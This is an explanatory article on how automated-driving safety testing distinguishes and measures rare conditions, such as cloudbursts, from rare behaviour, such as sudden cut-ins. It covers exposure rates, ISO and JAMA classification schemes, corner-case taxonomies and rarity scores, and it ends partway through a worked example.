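# Rare conditions and rare behaviour in driving safety tests

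## What makes a driving situation rare?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human. Developers and regulators test these systems in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. Much of the effort goes into rare situations, because a good system seldom fails in ordinary traffic. "Rare" can describe a condition or a behaviour. A rare condition is an unusual state of the weather, the light, the road surface or the road layout that does not depend on what anyone chooses to do at the time. Rare behaviour is an action by another road user that is unusual for the place and the conditions.

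An automated car is travelling in the motorway lane nearest a slip road, and a van is coming down the slip road to merge ahead of it. In one version of this situation, a cloudburst has just begun. The van signals, matches the speed of the traffic and moves into a long gap, as hundreds of vans do there every day. In the other version, the afternoon is dry and clear, and the van cuts into the car's lane without signalling, half a second ahead of the car, and brakes.

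The automated car is the ego vehicle, the vehicle whose driving system is being tested. The van is an agent, any other road user that can move or choose, such as a driver, cyclist, pedestrian or animal. Each version of the merge is a scenario, a sequence of moments in traffic together with the road, the conditions and what every agent does. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a scenario from a scene, which is a snapshot of the road and everything on it that can move.

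In both versions, the ADS has to sense the van, predict where it will go, plan its own path and speed, and steer and brake to follow that plan. EU law divides the driving task in a similar way. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) separates operational functions, such as braking for an emerging hazard, from tactical ones, such as choosing a lane or accepting a gap. A March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, rewrote the tactical part to expressly include perceiving the surroundings as well as planning, deciding on and executing manoeuvres.

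The cloudburst mostly makes the first and last of these steps harder, because rain degrades camera and laser sensor data and the car takes longer to stop on a wet road. The dry cut-in is difficult because a reasonable prediction turns out wrong and the planner has very little time to recover, though sensing is barely affected.

### Rare compared with what?

A condition or behaviour is rare only relative to a reference distribution, the body of driving it is compared with, such as all trips in one city in one year or all the driving a company has recorded. Cloudbursts are routine in Singapore but unusual in Phoenix, and a tight merge that would startle drivers on a rural motorway may be normal on a crowded ring road.

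Researchers who search recordings for unusual material generally define rarity relative to those recordings. *VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) used a model that handles both images and text to summarise each image as a set of keywords, then selected images whose keywords seldom occurred in the collection. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) estimated how densely similar objects cluster in an object detector's internal representation, and counted objects in sparse regions as rare. Both methods measure rarity within a dataset, which can differ from rarity on the road. A type of delivery tricycle that is missing from the recordings may be common in the next city a company enters.

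Another approach is to count events against driving time. *Exposure* is how often, or for what share of driving time, a vehicle meets a given condition or event. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) expresses it as the expected number of times a scenario occurs per hour of driving. The method then looks for a range of scenario parameters that leaves out only cases a vehicle would meet at a small, chosen rate per hour. Measuring rarity as a rate lets people who disagree about whether a situation is rare compare figures.

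That method counts only scenarios within the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. The EU regulation and the engineering standard SAE J3016 define the ODD in nearly the same words, and both mention limits on environment, geography and time of day, along with traffic or road features that must be present or absent. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) treats the ODD as a subset of everything a vehicle could meet on the road. Its example is an ODD limited to motorways, with no pedestrians and speeds up to 60 km/h.

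A company may run its vehicles in conditions outside their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they are designed to drive in. BSI (2023), the British standards body, calls the real conditions of a deployment the "target operational domain". A frequency that counts only driving inside the ODD can therefore leave out a storm that a vehicle gets caught in. A developer can also lower the measured frequency of storms by excluding them from the ODD, without changing how often its vehicles encounter them.

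### Rare, dangerous and difficult

People often use "rare" as shorthand for dangerous or for difficult, and each of the three can occur without the other two.

A driving situation can be rare, dangerous or difficult without being the other two. A partial solar eclipse over a dry, empty road is rare, but a driver does not need to do anything about it. A queue of stopped cars at the end of a fast road is dangerous because a vehicle that fails to brake may kill someone, but commuters meet them every day, and stopping for one in clear view is easy. A parked car far down a side street, almost entirely hidden behind another parked car, is difficult to detect, but it is a common sight and matters little to a vehicle that is not going down that street.

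The EU regulation does not clearly separate the first two. Its definition of "critical scenarios" covers both edge cases, such as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, and system shortcomings in heavy rain or low sun that lead to emergency operation. Heavy rain is not exceptionally improbable in most of Europe. The category makes sense for approving vehicles, where an authority wants to cover every kind of trouble, but calling a situation critical does not show how often it occurs.

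A situation can be dangerous when it occurs but rare enough to cause few injuries overall. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) illustrates this with a fallen tree on a German motorway. Assuming one such tree every five years, it calculates about 6 encounters per billion hours of driving. It then assumes the worst case, in which the lane is fully blocked, the system does not react and no driver intervenes. With a one-in-ten chance of the injury level in question, the result is about 0.6 such injuries per billion hours, even though the vehicle hits the tree every time. Whether that risk is acceptable is a separate judgement, which requires separate numbers for the frequency, the chance of failure and the chance of injury.

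Rarity and difficulty are harder to distinguish, because systems that learn from data tend to do badly on both rare and difficult cases. Jiang and colleagues separate them by asking whether more data would help. Pedestrians in Halloween costumes are rare, and a detector makes mistakes on them because it has seen few, so more examples reduce the error. A distant or heavily obscured object that returns only a handful of laser points is hard, because it would be just as ambiguous after a thousand more examples. When the researchers removed the hard objects from those on which their detectors disagreed, rare objects made up a much larger share of the remainder. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) also points out that some rare cases are easy for a learned system, even when developers had no example of them.

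Difficulty has to be defined differently for prediction. In *Critical Example Mining for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Flow-based Generative Models*, Ding and Zhao (2024) used eight-second vehicle tracks from two American freeways, with three seconds for the model to observe and five to predict. They scored how common each opening was and how common each whole track was, and counted a case as hard when the opening was common but the whole track was rare. The hardest 5% by this measure, selected without using any prediction model, produced errors up to 108.1% above the average in existing models. These cases included sudden braking and abandoned lane changes.

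"Hard" has nearly opposite meanings in these two studies. Jiang and colleagues use it for the difficulty that remains after rarity is accounted for. Ding and Zhao use it for a form of rarity, in which a situation begins in a usual way and continues in an unusual one. The van in the dry merge is hard only in Ding and Zhao's sense, because the sensors have a perfect view of it throughout.

### A formula for expected failures

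A short formula keeps these quantities apart:

R = Σ_e p(e) × Σ_b p(b|e) × F(e,b)

Here e is a condition, such as dry weather or a cloudburst, and p(e) is how often it occurs in the reference distribution. The behaviour of the other agents is b, and p(b|e) is the probability of that behaviour given the condition. It is conditional because people drive differently in the rain. F(e,b) is the probability that the tested system fails when it meets that condition and that behaviour together, and Σ means adding up over all cases. R is then the expected number of failures per scenario, and multiplying it by the number of scenarios per hour gives an hourly rate.

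In an example with invented figures, a cloudburst occurs during 1 in every 100 merges, and drivers cut in sharply in 2 of every 1,000 dry merges but only 1 of every 1,000 wet ones.

| Situation | Occurrences per million merges | Chance of failure, F | Expected failures per million merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, ordinary merge | 988,020 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 |
| Dry, sharp cut-in | 1,980 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.98 |
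| Cloudburst, ordinary merge | 9,990 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.00 |
| Cloudburst, sharp cut-in | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.50 |
| All merges | 1,000,000 | | 4.47 |

A test team that stages cut-ins on a dry track learns about the first two rows. A team that waits for rain and drives in ordinary traffic learns about the third. Each team has fixed one of the two variables and examined a slice of F. Neither has learned anything directly about the fourth row, where the condition and the behaviour are both rare and this imaginary system fails most often. The chance of failure in that row can't be calculated from the other three. The first row matters too, because merges with a common condition and common behaviour are so numerous that they account for almost one failure per million merges.

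Published methods often compute part of this sum. Feng and colleagues hold the number of lanes, the road type and the weather fixed, and vary what the surrounding vehicles do. For a cut-in, they vary the gap and the difference in speed at the moment the other vehicle crosses over. They multiply the chance of an accident in each variant by the frequency of that variant and add up the results, which gives the inner sum of R for one value of e. They choose which variants to test by ranking them on frequency and challenge combined, and they object that most earlier methods give too much weight to the worst case.

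*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses the simplest form of the same structure, in which the rate of hazardous behaviour is the frequency of a trigger times the chance of hazardous behaviour given that trigger. Such a split might let a team measure the two factors from different data. A company that moves to a rainier city needs new values of p(e) and p(b|e), but it can keep its old F only if e and b describe situations finely enough. If "rain" meant drizzle in the first city and means cloudbursts in the second, the old F is wrong.

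### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that the rare events are safety-critical ones, meaning crashes and near misses, and that they are rare within a space of very many variables. They call this combination the curse of rarity. Engineers commonly speak instead of a "long tail" of unusual situations, usually without defining it. Liu and Feng think this describes the problem badly and that the shape of the distribution is irrelevant.

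Near misses belong in the definition because, as Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint explains, a system that learns only from crashes has examples of what went wrong but no examples of successful avoidance. The preprint also distinguishes rarity from the older "curse of dimensionality", the growth in the amount of data needed as the number of variables rises. Estimating a function of d variables to within an error ε on a grid can take on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations. With an error of 0.1, two variables need about 100 evaluations and ten need about 10 billion. Driving has far more than ten variables, including weather, road type and the movements of every nearby agent.

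Rare situations are hard for a neural network to learn from. The network learns through repeated small adjustments to its parameters. For each adjustment, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the parameters, and averages those changes. Liu and Feng suppose that the changes from ordinary examples cancel out on average, so that only safety-critical examples carry useful information. But they never cancel exactly in a finite batch. When ordinary examples outnumber critical ones by a million to one, the noise they leave is much larger than the contribution from the critical examples.

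Liu and Feng's theorem quantifies this by comparing an average over all the pushes with one that sets the ordinary pushes to zero. Both averages are correct in the long run, but the variance of the first is at least 1/p times that of the second, where p is the probability of a critical event. For a one-in-a-million event, the factor is at least a million. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth, which is true when the bound is written as 10^r, with r equal to minus the base-10 logarithm of p. The result also assumes that the pushes from critical and ordinary examples have the same average squared size, which they consider most plausible early in training. They do not claim that either assumption holds exactly in practice.

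There is an awkward consequence. The safer a system becomes, the fewer critical events it produces, and the less it has to learn from.

A vehicle that seldom crashes has to drive hundreds of millions of miles, by an estimate that Liu and Feng cite, before its crash rate can be measured reliably. Staged scenarios reduce the driving needed, but many existing methods can handle only short episodes with a few moving agents, because the number of possible scenarios grows so quickly with each added moment or agent.

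None of this identifies which kind of rarity is responsible for a failure. Liu and Feng list weather, road infrastructure and differences in behaviour together as sources of complexity, and their examples of what can go wrong include both misidentifying an unknown object and mispredicting a pedestrian. Their definition selects events by how they affect safety, regardless of cause. In the formula, a failure can be rare because p(e) is small, because p(b|e) is small, or because F is small in ordinary traffic. If two systems crashed equally often, one only in cloudbursts and the other only when vans cut in, the curse of rarity would apply equally to both, but their developers would need quite different tests to find the fault.

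## Where is the line between a rare condition and rare behaviour?

A cloudburst is clearly a condition and a van cutting in without signalling is clearly behaviour, but other situations are harder to place. Examples include water covering one lane of a road, a flagger (a worker who directs traffic by hand) waving cars past roadworks, a junction where the signals have lost power, debris that has fallen off a truck, and a pedestrian standing out of sight behind a parked van.

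Engineers have schemes that sort situations like these by what is physically present, by where the difficulty appears in the sensor data, or by which part of the driving task goes wrong. Nobody designed these schemes to separate rare conditions from rare behaviour, and they treat the five cases above quite differently.

### Sorting by what is in the world

Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, divided a location and everything happening there into six layers:

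1. The road network and the objects that guide traffic, including lanes, markings, signs, signals and potholes.
2. Roadside structures, such as buildings, trees, guardrails and street lamps.
3. Temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks signs or a fallen tree lying across the road.
4. Dynamic objects, including vehicles, pedestrians, animals and balls.
5. Environmental conditions, meaning weather, light and whether the road is dry, wet or icy.
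6. Digital information, such as messages between vehicles and the current state of traffic signals.

The model began as four layers in Schuldt's doctoral thesis, and researchers in PEGASUS, a German project on automated motorway driving, later extended it. Schuldt put road markings in the first layer and signs in the second. A later version put both in the second, and Scholtes and colleagues moved both to the first.

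Layer 4 covers anything that can move, whether or not it does, so separating it from the other layers does not separate behaviour from conditions. It includes parked cars, dustbins awaiting collection and a drink can lying in the road. The cause of a movement makes no difference, so a traffic cone is in Layer 4 while it topples, whether the wind or a construction vehicle knocked it over. Scholtes and colleagues wanted a description of what anyone could observe, without goals or expectations, so they class a police officer directing traffic as a pedestrian with an optional note attached.

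This model classifies things more by when they change than by whether someone chose them. Layers 1 to 3 hold only what stays fixed for the whole scenario, and changes that happen during it go in Layer 4 or above. A tree can therefore belong to three layers at different times, as a roadside structure while it stands, a dynamic object while it falls and a temporary change once it lies on the road. How long a change can last and still count as temporary is unsettled. An earlier version of the model set a limit of one day, but German guidance on road markings has a category for temporary markings that stay longer than 180 days, and Scholtes and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

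The layers are useful for building simulations. An engineer can describe a junction once in Layers 1 and 2, then reuse it with many recordings of traffic. To test a planner alone, the engineer can keep the road and the moving objects and leave out the weather. By design, the model omits tyre grip, which depends on the tyre as well as the road, and blocked views, which depend on where the observer is. Software can calculate both from the description, and must do so when the test involves sensing or braking.

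### Sorting by where the difficulty shows in the data

Researchers in machine learning often call an unusual and potentially dangerous situation a corner case. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sorted corner cases for cameras into five levels, ordered by how hard they are to detect:

- At the pixel level, part or all of the image is faulty, for example because of a dead pixel or overexposure.
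- At the domain level, everything looks different but means the same, as when a company takes a system trained in Europe to the United States.
- At the object level, the image contains a thing that the system has never learned.
- At the scene level, familiar things appear in an unfamiliar place or number.
- At the scenario level, the difficulty only becomes visible over several images, as when a person suddenly walks into the road.

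*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extended the scheme to radar and to lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It also added a category for cases that arise from the learning method itself. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) addressed how to describe such cases in a form that software can interpret.

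Rare behaviour mostly shows up at the scenario level, but the levels group problems by the evidence needed to notice them, not by their cause. An ostrich walking calmly along the verge is an object-level case if the training data contained no ostriches, even though its movement poses no difficulty. Rain can appear at two levels, as a drop that blurs part of the image or as a change in how the whole street looks. Once a developer has added enough examples of ostriches to the training data, the bird is no longer a corner case, but its layer in the six-layer model stays the same.

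In *Space, Time, and Interaction*, Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues (2022) proposed a related scheme that deals with movement directly. They defined trajectory corner cases as unusual tracks of road users that matter for the vehicle's task, and sorted them by cause and by the data needed to recognise them. For example, a car that halts halfway along a street looks odd from its track alone, but not when the recording includes the pedestrian it is waiting for.

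These schemes suit people who search recordings or collect training data. A team can look for unknown objects in single images, but needs sequences, and often a map, to look for strange manoeuvres.

### Sorting by the driving task

The *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (version 4.0, March 2026) from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) starts instead from the driving task. It divides the task into perception, decision and operation, and lists what can disrupt each of them. JAMA considers it unrealistic to classify the driving environment completely, because weather and traffic combine in effectively endless ways.

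In a perception disturbance, the sensors miss something that is there or detect something that isn't there. A traffic disturbance is a potentially hazardous combination of road geometry, the ego vehicle's manoeuvre, and the positions and movements of other road users. In a vehicle-dynamics disturbance, the system perceives and decides correctly but cannot properly control the car's motion, for instance because of a crosswind or a slippery surface.

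ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the international standard ISO 34502, similarly divides critical scenarios into traffic-related, perception-related and vehicle-control-related ones. It covers only limited-access highways, whereas JAMA also covers general roads. ISO defines a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor, meaning something that raises the probability or severity of harm, whether or not the scenario is rare. The analysis covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, and leaves out the weaknesses of a particular learned model. Engineers can therefore reuse much of it for different systems, which they could not do with a list of objects that one model has never seen.

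This kind of scheme splits "rain" into several categories. JAMA points out that the word may be enough for a person, but that an ADS needs it broken down into physical effects, such as weaker sensor signals and less grip between tyre and road. For radar, JAMA lists an even film of water on the sensor as a cause of missed objects, while separate drops can cause both missed objects and false detections. Rain in the air and spray from vehicles have their own entries. A test on a wetted track under a clear sky can examine grip but leave most of the sensor effects untested.

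The physical approach also lets testers substitute one cause of sensor trouble for another. JAMA tabulates these causes against the physical mechanisms through which they act. It treats causes that share a mechanism as interchangeable, provided that the one tested is at least as severe as anything expected within the ODD. If heavy snow and heavy rain weakened a radar signal in the same way, a team could test with whichever was easier to reproduce, and the rarity of the original cause would matter very little.

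The scheme puts road geometry mainly in the traffic class, because a merge or a junction determines which paths can cross. If the scheme separated conditions from behaviour, geometry would be grouped with the weather instead. Geometry also appears under perception, because the crest of a hill can hide a car, and among the forces that act on the vehicle body, where curves and slopes are listed beside wind.

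JAMA defines scenarios for encounters with other vehicles by combining four types of road, the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and a surrounding vehicle's movement. The surrounding vehicle may drive straight, change lane or swerve, or turn. JAMA excludes combinations that cannot occur or that do not obstruct the ego vehicle, leaving 58 scenarios.

| Type of road | Ego vehicle goes straight | Ego vehicle changes lane or turns | Total |
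|---|---|---|---|
| No junction | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Merge | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Branch | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Intersection | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| All | 29 | 29 | 58 |

In half of the scenarios, the ego vehicle is changing lane or turning, so a "traffic disturbance" can begin with the ego vehicle. JAMA claims the matrix comprehensively covers interactions between two vehicles. It treats longer chains as sequences, such as a leading car braking, the ego vehicle swerving to avoid it, and another car moving into the same gap. Pedestrians have a separate set of eight scenarios, and motorcycles need additional ones because they can travel between other vehicles in a lane.

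The matrix does not distinguish common behaviour from rare behaviour. A van that merges with plenty of room and a van that cuts in only half a second ahead of the car are in the same cell. They differ only in numbers such as the gap and the relative speed, and JAMA takes the ranges for these from recorded traffic.

The perception class does not correspond to rare conditions either. It includes a polished tanker that produces confusing reflections while keeping to its lane, so another road user can cause the problem without behaving unusually. It also includes a bicycle rack that blocks one of the ego vehicle's own sensors. A blocked sensor is a state of the vehicle being tested, not a rare condition or rare behaviour. The same is true of a puncture, which JAMA puts under vehicle dynamics.

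### Five cases under three schemes

The table applies the schemes to the five cases from the start of this section. The publications do not discuss every case, so some placements are interpretations.

| Case | Six-layer model | Corner-case levels | JAMA classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded lane | Layer 5 for the wet surface, Layer 3 for markings under water | Domain or scene level | Perception for reflections, vehicle dynamics for grip |
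| Work zone with a flagger | Layer 3 for cones and signs, Layer 4 for the flagger | Scene level for the layout, scenario level for gestures | Perception for signs and outdated maps, no clear place for the flagger's instructions |
| Dark traffic signal | Layer 1 for the signal, Layer 6 for its state | Object level, or scenario level if one image is not enough | Perception if the system misreads it, traffic for crossing vehicles |
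| Debris from a truck | Layer 4 for the debris, Layer 3 for markings it covers at rest | Object level, or scenario level while it falls | Perception |
| Pedestrian behind a parked van | Layer 4 for both | Scenario level | Perception for the blocked view, traffic for stepping out |

The cause of the flooded lane is the least disputed, since every scheme treats it as something other than an agent's action. The schemes disagree about its effects, because a camera may mistake a reflection for an object and the car may lose grip. JAMA lists puddles among the causes of sensor trouble but excludes flooding from its evaluation of vehicle dynamics. That leaves a range between a puddle and a flood that is hard to classify, where the ADS mainly has to decide whether to enter the water.

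The parts of a work zone are easy to classify until a person starts directing traffic. Cones and temporary signs belong to Layer 3, and the excavator and the flagger belong to Layer 4. In JAMA's scheme, a map that does not show the closed lane is a perception problem, because the system is relying on wrong information. But the pedestrian scenarios cover only people who are in the ego vehicle's path or entering it. JAMA expressly excludes a person standing still outside the path as not critical. That excludes a flagger holding up a stop sign from the verge, even though a car that ignores the sign may drive into oncoming traffic. A developer could test for the flagger in JAMA's evaluation of normal driving, which includes compliance with traffic rules, but the pedestrian scenarios alone would not prompt anyone to do so.

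A dark signal causes a similar difficulty. JAMA's list of perception problems includes dirty, distant and flickering signals, all of which could make a working signal look unlit. A system may also detect correctly that the signal is off but be unable to decide how to proceed. For this kind of decision failure, the matrix describes what crossing vehicles do but not which rules they are following.

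How debris is classified depends heavily on how the categories are worded. Scholtes and colleagues put a fallen tree at rest in Layer 3 but a drink can at rest in Layer 4, because Layer 3 may contain only kinds of object that already exist in Layers 1 and 2. Those layers include trees but not mattresses, so a mattress stays in Layer 4 even when it has stopped moving. JAMA counts fallen objects as obstacles that the sensors must recognise. It treats cargo that looks likely to fall as a "pre-critical" condition and sets no common test for it, because it regards anticipating such hazards as something for manufacturers to compete on.

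JAMA's scheme needs two entries to describe the pedestrian behind the van. In its 58 vehicle scenarios, JAMA assumes that the ego vehicle can always detect surrounding vehicles, and it handles blocked views separately, under perception. Stepping out is one of the pedestrian scenarios in the traffic class. A car could pass separate tests with a visible pedestrian stepping out and a hidden one staying put, and still hit someone who steps out from behind a van.

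### Can it react, and does it last?

One way to draw the line is to count something as behaviour if it comes from someone who can react to the ego vehicle. A merging driver can slow down and a flagger can jump clear, while rain, floodwater and a mattress on the road can't react. This distinction affects which type of test a team needs. The team can check whether a detector finds cars in the rain by replaying recorded sensor data. But a replay of a merging van becomes misleading as soon as the ego vehicle brakes differently from the car that made the recording, because a real driver might have responded to the change. The team then needs a closed-loop test, in which the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next.

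The ability to react does not reliably separate rare behaviour from rare conditions. Many traffic signals respond to approaching vehicles, but they follow a program, and nobody would call a green light rare behaviour. A pedestrian who steps out while looking at a phone is behaving, but reacts no more than a rolling ball does. The danger often comes from people who could react but don't. Animals can react too, yet JAMA lists them as obstacles on the road, alongside fallen objects. That is reasonable for a sensor engineer, because a deer has to be detected before its next move matters, but it is the wrong group for anyone modelling what the deer will do.

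Another possible criterion is whether something persists or happens at a particular moment. This is close to the division between Layers 1 to 3 and Layer 4. A persistent feature can go on a map, and a test team can set it up before the car arrives. If the event is momentary, the team has to time it relative to the car.

This division does not always hold, because weather can change suddenly and behaviour can last. A gust can strike as a car leaves a tunnel, and JAMA's own examples include a sudden change from dry road to wet. A delivery driver may block a lane for an hour, and a wrong-way driver may continue for several kilometres. Scholtes and colleagues give an example of behaviour that is treated as a change to the road. When dense traffic starts driving on the hard shoulder, the model records the shoulder's changed use in Layer 3.

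The classification also depends on when the recording begins. If a scenario starts ten seconds before a load falls off a truck, the fall is an event, but if it starts ten seconds afterwards, the load on the road is a condition. A developer could turn many events into conditions by trimming the start of each recording, although the car on the road would face the same hazards.

By either criterion, steady rain is a condition, since it lasts and cannot react, and a sudden cut-in is behaviour, since it is brief and comes from someone who can. The criteria give conflicting answers for falling cargo, which is brief but cannot react, and for the flagger, who may stand there all afternoon but can respond to every car. Most borderline cases are mixed in one of these two ways. Choosing one criterion over the other would change how they are classified without making them any clearer.

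Sorting the parts of a situation works better than sorting the situation as a whole. In the work zone, the cones and the narrowed lane are conditions, and the flagger's signals are behaviour. The parked van is a condition for as long as it stays parked, while stepping out from behind it is behaviour. Debris already on the road is a condition. A load that falls during the scenario fits neither definition well, because the truck driver did not choose it, and a test plan should list it separately so that it isn't left out.

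The parts still affect one another. In the formula for expected failures, the dark signal belongs in e, the condition, and what drivers do at the junction belongs in b, the behaviour. The probability p(b|e) changes a great deal when the power fails. Edging out into crossing traffic is rare and dangerous when the signals are working, but it may be the only way to get across when they are dark. A count that combined the two junctions would record ordinary driving as rare behaviour.

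## How is each kind of rarity measured?

Engineers usually measure a condition, such as heavy rain, as a share of driving time or distance, because it can last for an hour. They usually measure a behaviour, such as a van cutting in, as a number of events per hour or per kilometre, because it can be over in a couple of seconds.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams, uses a separate calculation for each kind of rarity. For a short event, such as a slower car suddenly entering the lane, the analyst multiplies the number of events per hour by the chance that the system mishandles one. For a lasting situation, the analyst multiplies its share of driving time by the number of failures per hour spent in it. If vans cut in sharply once every ten hours and the system mishandles 1 in 10,000 of these events,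 the result is one failure per 100,000 hours of driving. The result is the same if heavy rain falls for 1% of driving time and the system fails once per 1,000 hours of rain.

Some conditions are brief. Gusts of wind, for example, make more sense to count than to time. Some lasting situations involve another road user, as in BMW's example of following a truck.

An analyst can convert a rate into a share of time by multiplying the number of occurrences per hour by their average length in hours. Very different patterns can produce the same share. Heavy rain 1% of the time could mean a 36-second shower every hour or a one-hour storm every 100 hours. A system that has trouble only when a dry road turns wet would fail far more often in the first climate.

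### Exposure in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the international standard on hazards caused by faults in vehicle electronics, allows both measures. Engineers sort situations into exposure classes from E0 ("almost never") to E4 ("very frequently"), as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes. They combine the class with how severe the harm could be and how easily the people involved could avoid it. For many situations, they can look up the class in a catalogue from the German car industry association. The catalogue is based on statistical data, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020).

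The standard's guidance classifies situations by duration or frequency. By duration, E2 covers situations that take up less than 1% of operating time, E3 covers those that take up 1% to 10%, and E4 covers those that take up more than 10%. By frequency, E2 covers situations that occur a few times a year, E3 covers those that occur once a month or more, and E4 covers those that occur on almost every drive.

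The choice between the two measures depends on the fault, not on whether the situation is a condition or a behaviour. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of an airbag that will not inflate. Nobody notices this fault until there is a collision, so the engineer asks how often collisions happen. Headlights that fail at night cause trouble at once, so the engineer asks what share of driving takes place at night.

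The frequency classes do not work well for automated fleets. Kugler Maag notes that engineers often assume a passenger car operates for 400 hours a year. A robotaxi that drives 4,000 hours a year would encounter a "few times a year" event every week or two, although the event is no more common per hour. The share of time spent in darkness or rain would stay the same if the robotaxi drove at the same times of day and in the same places.

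ISO published the current edition of the part on hazard analysis in 2018 and has marked it for revision. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in glare. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 describes exposure instead as the probability of encountering triggering conditions while the function is in operation. That probability needs a stated period, because the chance of meeting almost any condition approaches 1 over a long enough operating life.

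### Where does heavy rain begin?

To measure what share of the time a condition occurs, a test team has to define when it starts. The team can borrow thresholds from meteorology. American forecasters count rain as heavy above about 7.6 mm per hour, fog means visibility below 1 km, and civil twilight ends when the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon. These limits were not chosen for cameras or lidar, so a developer whose sensors become less reliable at 3 mm of rain per hour should use that threshold instead. The lower threshold makes "rain" more common and failures within it less frequent.

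The measured rarity of a condition also depends on whether the unit is distance or time. Traffic slows down in heavy rain, so heavy rain makes up a larger share of driving time than of distance. If cars drive at half their usual speed in heavy rain, 1% of the distance takes about 2% of the time.

In simulated data, the share of wet driving depends on which weather parameter is used to measure it. *TaCarla* (Gorgülü, Dağ and colleagues, 2026) presents 2.85 million frames of driving from the CARLA simulator, which sets each weather parameter on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper classes 40 to 80 as a medium effect and 80 to 100 as a heavy one. Medium and heavy effects together make up 44% of the dataset for precipitation, 63% for precipitation deposits (water left on the ground) and 20% for wetness. None of these figures describes the climate of a real place, because the scale has no physical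 units and the simulation's settings determined the weather.

### How strange was that manoeuvre?

Researchers measure how rare a behaviour is by comparing what a road user did with what a model predicted, because no instrument measures behaviour the way a rain gauge measures rain. They make this comparison in several ways.

Prediction error is the distance between the path a model predicted and the path the road user took. It is easy to compute, but it can be large when nothing unusual has happened. For example, if half the traffic goes each way at a fork, a model that always predicts the left branch will be wrong by many metres half the time. A large error may also come from a poor model.

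Estimated density avoids the first problem. A model learns how recorded tracks are distributed and gives a low density to tracks unlike the others, as Ding and Zhao's did with the freeway data. Both branches of the fork have a high density because many cars take each one. However, a density doesn't show how often sharp cut-ins happen. To find that frequency, a researcher still has to decide which tracks count as sharp cut-ins and divide their number by the hours of driving.

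"Surprise" usually means the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave an action just before it happened. An action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of about 10 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in a million has about 20. The score depends on what came before the action. A van that cuts in after signalling is less surprising than one that cuts in without warning, and a driver who brakes hard behind a stopped queue may not be surprising at all.

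All these scores measure rarity relative to the model's training data. To get p(b|e) from such a model, a team has to give it the weather and road layout as inputs. The team also has to count events rather than frames, because at ten frames per second a single two-second swerve produces twenty high scores.

### One score for both kinds

Gorgülü and colleagues also offer a single rarity score, based on short descriptions that a rule-based program writes for each scene. They adapted it from inverse document frequency, a measure that search engines use to give more weight to uncommon words:

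Rarity(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ_w log[(1 + L) / (1 + n(w))]

Here W is the description, |W| is the number of words in it, L is the number of sentences in the collection, and n(w) is the number of those sentences that contain the word w. The formula gives rarer words higher values, then averages the values over the description. Gorgülü and colleagues rescale the results so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1.

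In an invented collection of 999,999 sentences, a word that occurs in all of them has a value of log(1), which is 0, and a word that occurs in 999 of them has a value of log(1,000), or about 6.9. Suppose two ten-word descriptions each have nine words that occur in every sentence and one that occurs in 999. The uncommon word is "cones" in one description and "swerved" in the other. Both descriptions score 0.69 before rescaling, even though the cones are a condition and the swerve is a behaviour, so nobody could tell from the score which kind of test to run.

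The score also depends on the ego vehicle's own actions. One illustration in *TaCarla* shows the ego vehicle overtaking bicycles, which scores higher than just following the route, even though the cyclists may be riding normally. Weather doesn't seem to affect the score, because the program writes the descriptions from labels for lanes, objects and the route, while the dataset stores weather separately. A cut-in in dense fog should therefore get the same score as one in sunshine.

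Averaging over words also hides rare combinations. If a collection has many cyclists and many motorways, a description of a cyclist on a motorway can score low for rarity even if it is the only one. If every frame contributes a sentence, the score reflects how long events last, so a slow manoeuvre looks more common than a quick one that happens just as often.

The score did help to select training data. Gorgülü and colleagues trained a planner called PlanT with all the samples and again with only those that scored above 0. On simulated routes in a town outside the training data, the planner's driving score was 52.95 with all the samples and 59.25 with the selected ones. A mixed score is reasonable for this purpose because a planner needs practice with both cones and swerves, but a safety team would do better to score the two sets of words separately.

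### A million kilometres without a failure

Suppose a fleet drives 1,000,000 km without a failure. If heavy rain covers 1% of that distance and a pedestrian suddenly steps out once per 100,000 km, the fleet has driven 10,000 km in heavy rain and encountered a pedestrian stepping out ten times.

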